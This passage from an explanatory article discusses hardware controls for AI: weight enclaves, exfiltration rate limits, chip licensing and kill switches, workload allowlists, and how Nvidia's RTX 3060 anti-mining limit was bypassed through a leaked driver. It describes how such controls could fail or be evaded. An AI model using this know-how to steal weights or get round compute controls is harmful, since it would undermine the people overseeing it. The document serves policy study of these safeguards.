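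Current accelerators don't meet the standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial TEEs aren't designed to protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new hardware security features take years to develop.

The standard also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, stealing two terabytes of model weights would take nearly eight months, even if the signature checks failed.

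Signing is practical here because one company owns the chips, chooses the code and controls physical access, and at least two authorised people must be present. But the standard makes an exception for AI agents that do research. Their experiments involve newly written code that hasn't passed full human review, so they run outside the Weight Enclaves, on confined machines with limited privileges.

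### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one type of computation on chips it sells to the public. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for its graphics cards, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The company also offered miners a separate product.

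Nvidia promised that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent owners from removing the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining, and that going back to an older driver would not help, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*.

In March, miners got around the limit with a newer Nvidia driver, version 470.05, which the company had released to developers and to people testing early versions of Windows. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that the driver lacked the complete code for the limit. According to Notebookcheck, it raised the cards' speed from 25 million calculations (hashes) a second to between 45 and 50 million.

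In TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but Notebookcheck found that people could still download it elsewhere.

The driver was genuine, so nobody had to break the handshake. A limit that a vendor enforces through its own software can fail if the vendor approves even one faulty release. Enforcing an AI licence would also be far harder than enforcing the mining limit, which only required detecting one algorithm.

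This was one mistake in a consumer product, and a company would probably take more care with a safety control. Petrie and colleagues also propose that several states sign any change to shared rules, so one company's error would be less likely to reach the chips. Requiring several signatures would also slow repairs when a rule contained a mistake.

### Old chips and downloaded models

The RTX 3060's limit did not apply to cards that Nvidia had already sold, and new rules for AI chips would also miss chips sold before they took effect. Microsoft could eventually withdraw trust from old Windows drivers with an update, but an update cannot add a tamper-proof enclosure to a GPU that someone already has at home. Licensing through firmware might reach some existing chips if their owners agreed to install the firmware that restricts them.

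Petrie and colleagues concede that determined people will always find some unrestricted chips, and that their design can govern only the AI development that needs the most computing power. Many agents need far less computing power. The AgenTEE researchers ran an agent with a small model on an inexpensive single-board computer, although it ran slowly.

An equipped chip could encrypt the weights of future models it trains so that only other approved chips could run them, with the required safeguards in place. An unknown agent that rented such a model would be subject to those safeguards, even if the agent's own program ran on an ordinary laptop. The system would not cover models that people have already downloaded.

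Tegmark and Omohundro want to make compliance a worldwide standard for powerful hardware, so that a malicious user who downloaded a model's weights would have no powerful chip that would run them. This would work only if unrestricted chips became scarce, so they also want to control the factories that make GPUs.

### What a chip can tell about a workload

A chip often can't detect what its computations are for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching software for vulnerabilities, where the computation is the same whether someone wants to fix them or exploit them. A developer could also divide a large system into several smaller networks, each below a size limit. The proposed solutions are lower limits, reports on what each model is for, and inspections, all of which require information from outside the chip.

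An allowlist of workloads avoids some of this guesswork. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline set of permissions that stays in force after a licence expires. The table applies this baseline to a university whose licence has expired.

| Workload | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A student's agent using a small model on four chips | Runs | The group of chips is small and has only a slow connection to others |
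| A popular model with its safeguards, on 2,000 chips | Runs | An authority has signed this workload as safe |
| A new AI training run on 2,000 chips | Does not run | Nobody has signed it |
| A new climate simulation on 2,000 chips | Does not run | Nobody has signed it |

The chips don't need to tell a climate simulation and a training run apart, but climate researchers have to wait for approval. A student's unvetted agent runs without approval because Petrie and colleagues consider it futile to restrict computing on such a small scale.

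### Who controls the licences

If ordinary use of a chip requires a licence, whoever issues licences can switch the chip off by withholding one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose such a "kill switch", based on digital tokens that soon expire. Nvidia objected to these features in August 2025, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

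Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system could invite abuse and propose several protections. Anyone could inspect the design, which addresses Nvidia's complaint about secret backdoors but not the risk that someone steals or misuses a licensing key. Requiring signatures from several states would make that harder. The baseline permissions would limit what the authorities could take away, but they work as a guarantee only if they are hard to change, which would also make any loophole in them hard to close.

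The authorities could also use later updates to add requirements, such as making every chip report its location. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could technically prevent such updates. They think owners would probably be best protected if the chips were used for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners, and had no forced updates. Owners could then prove what their chips had run, but nobody could impose a new rule that made the chips refuse an unapproved agent.
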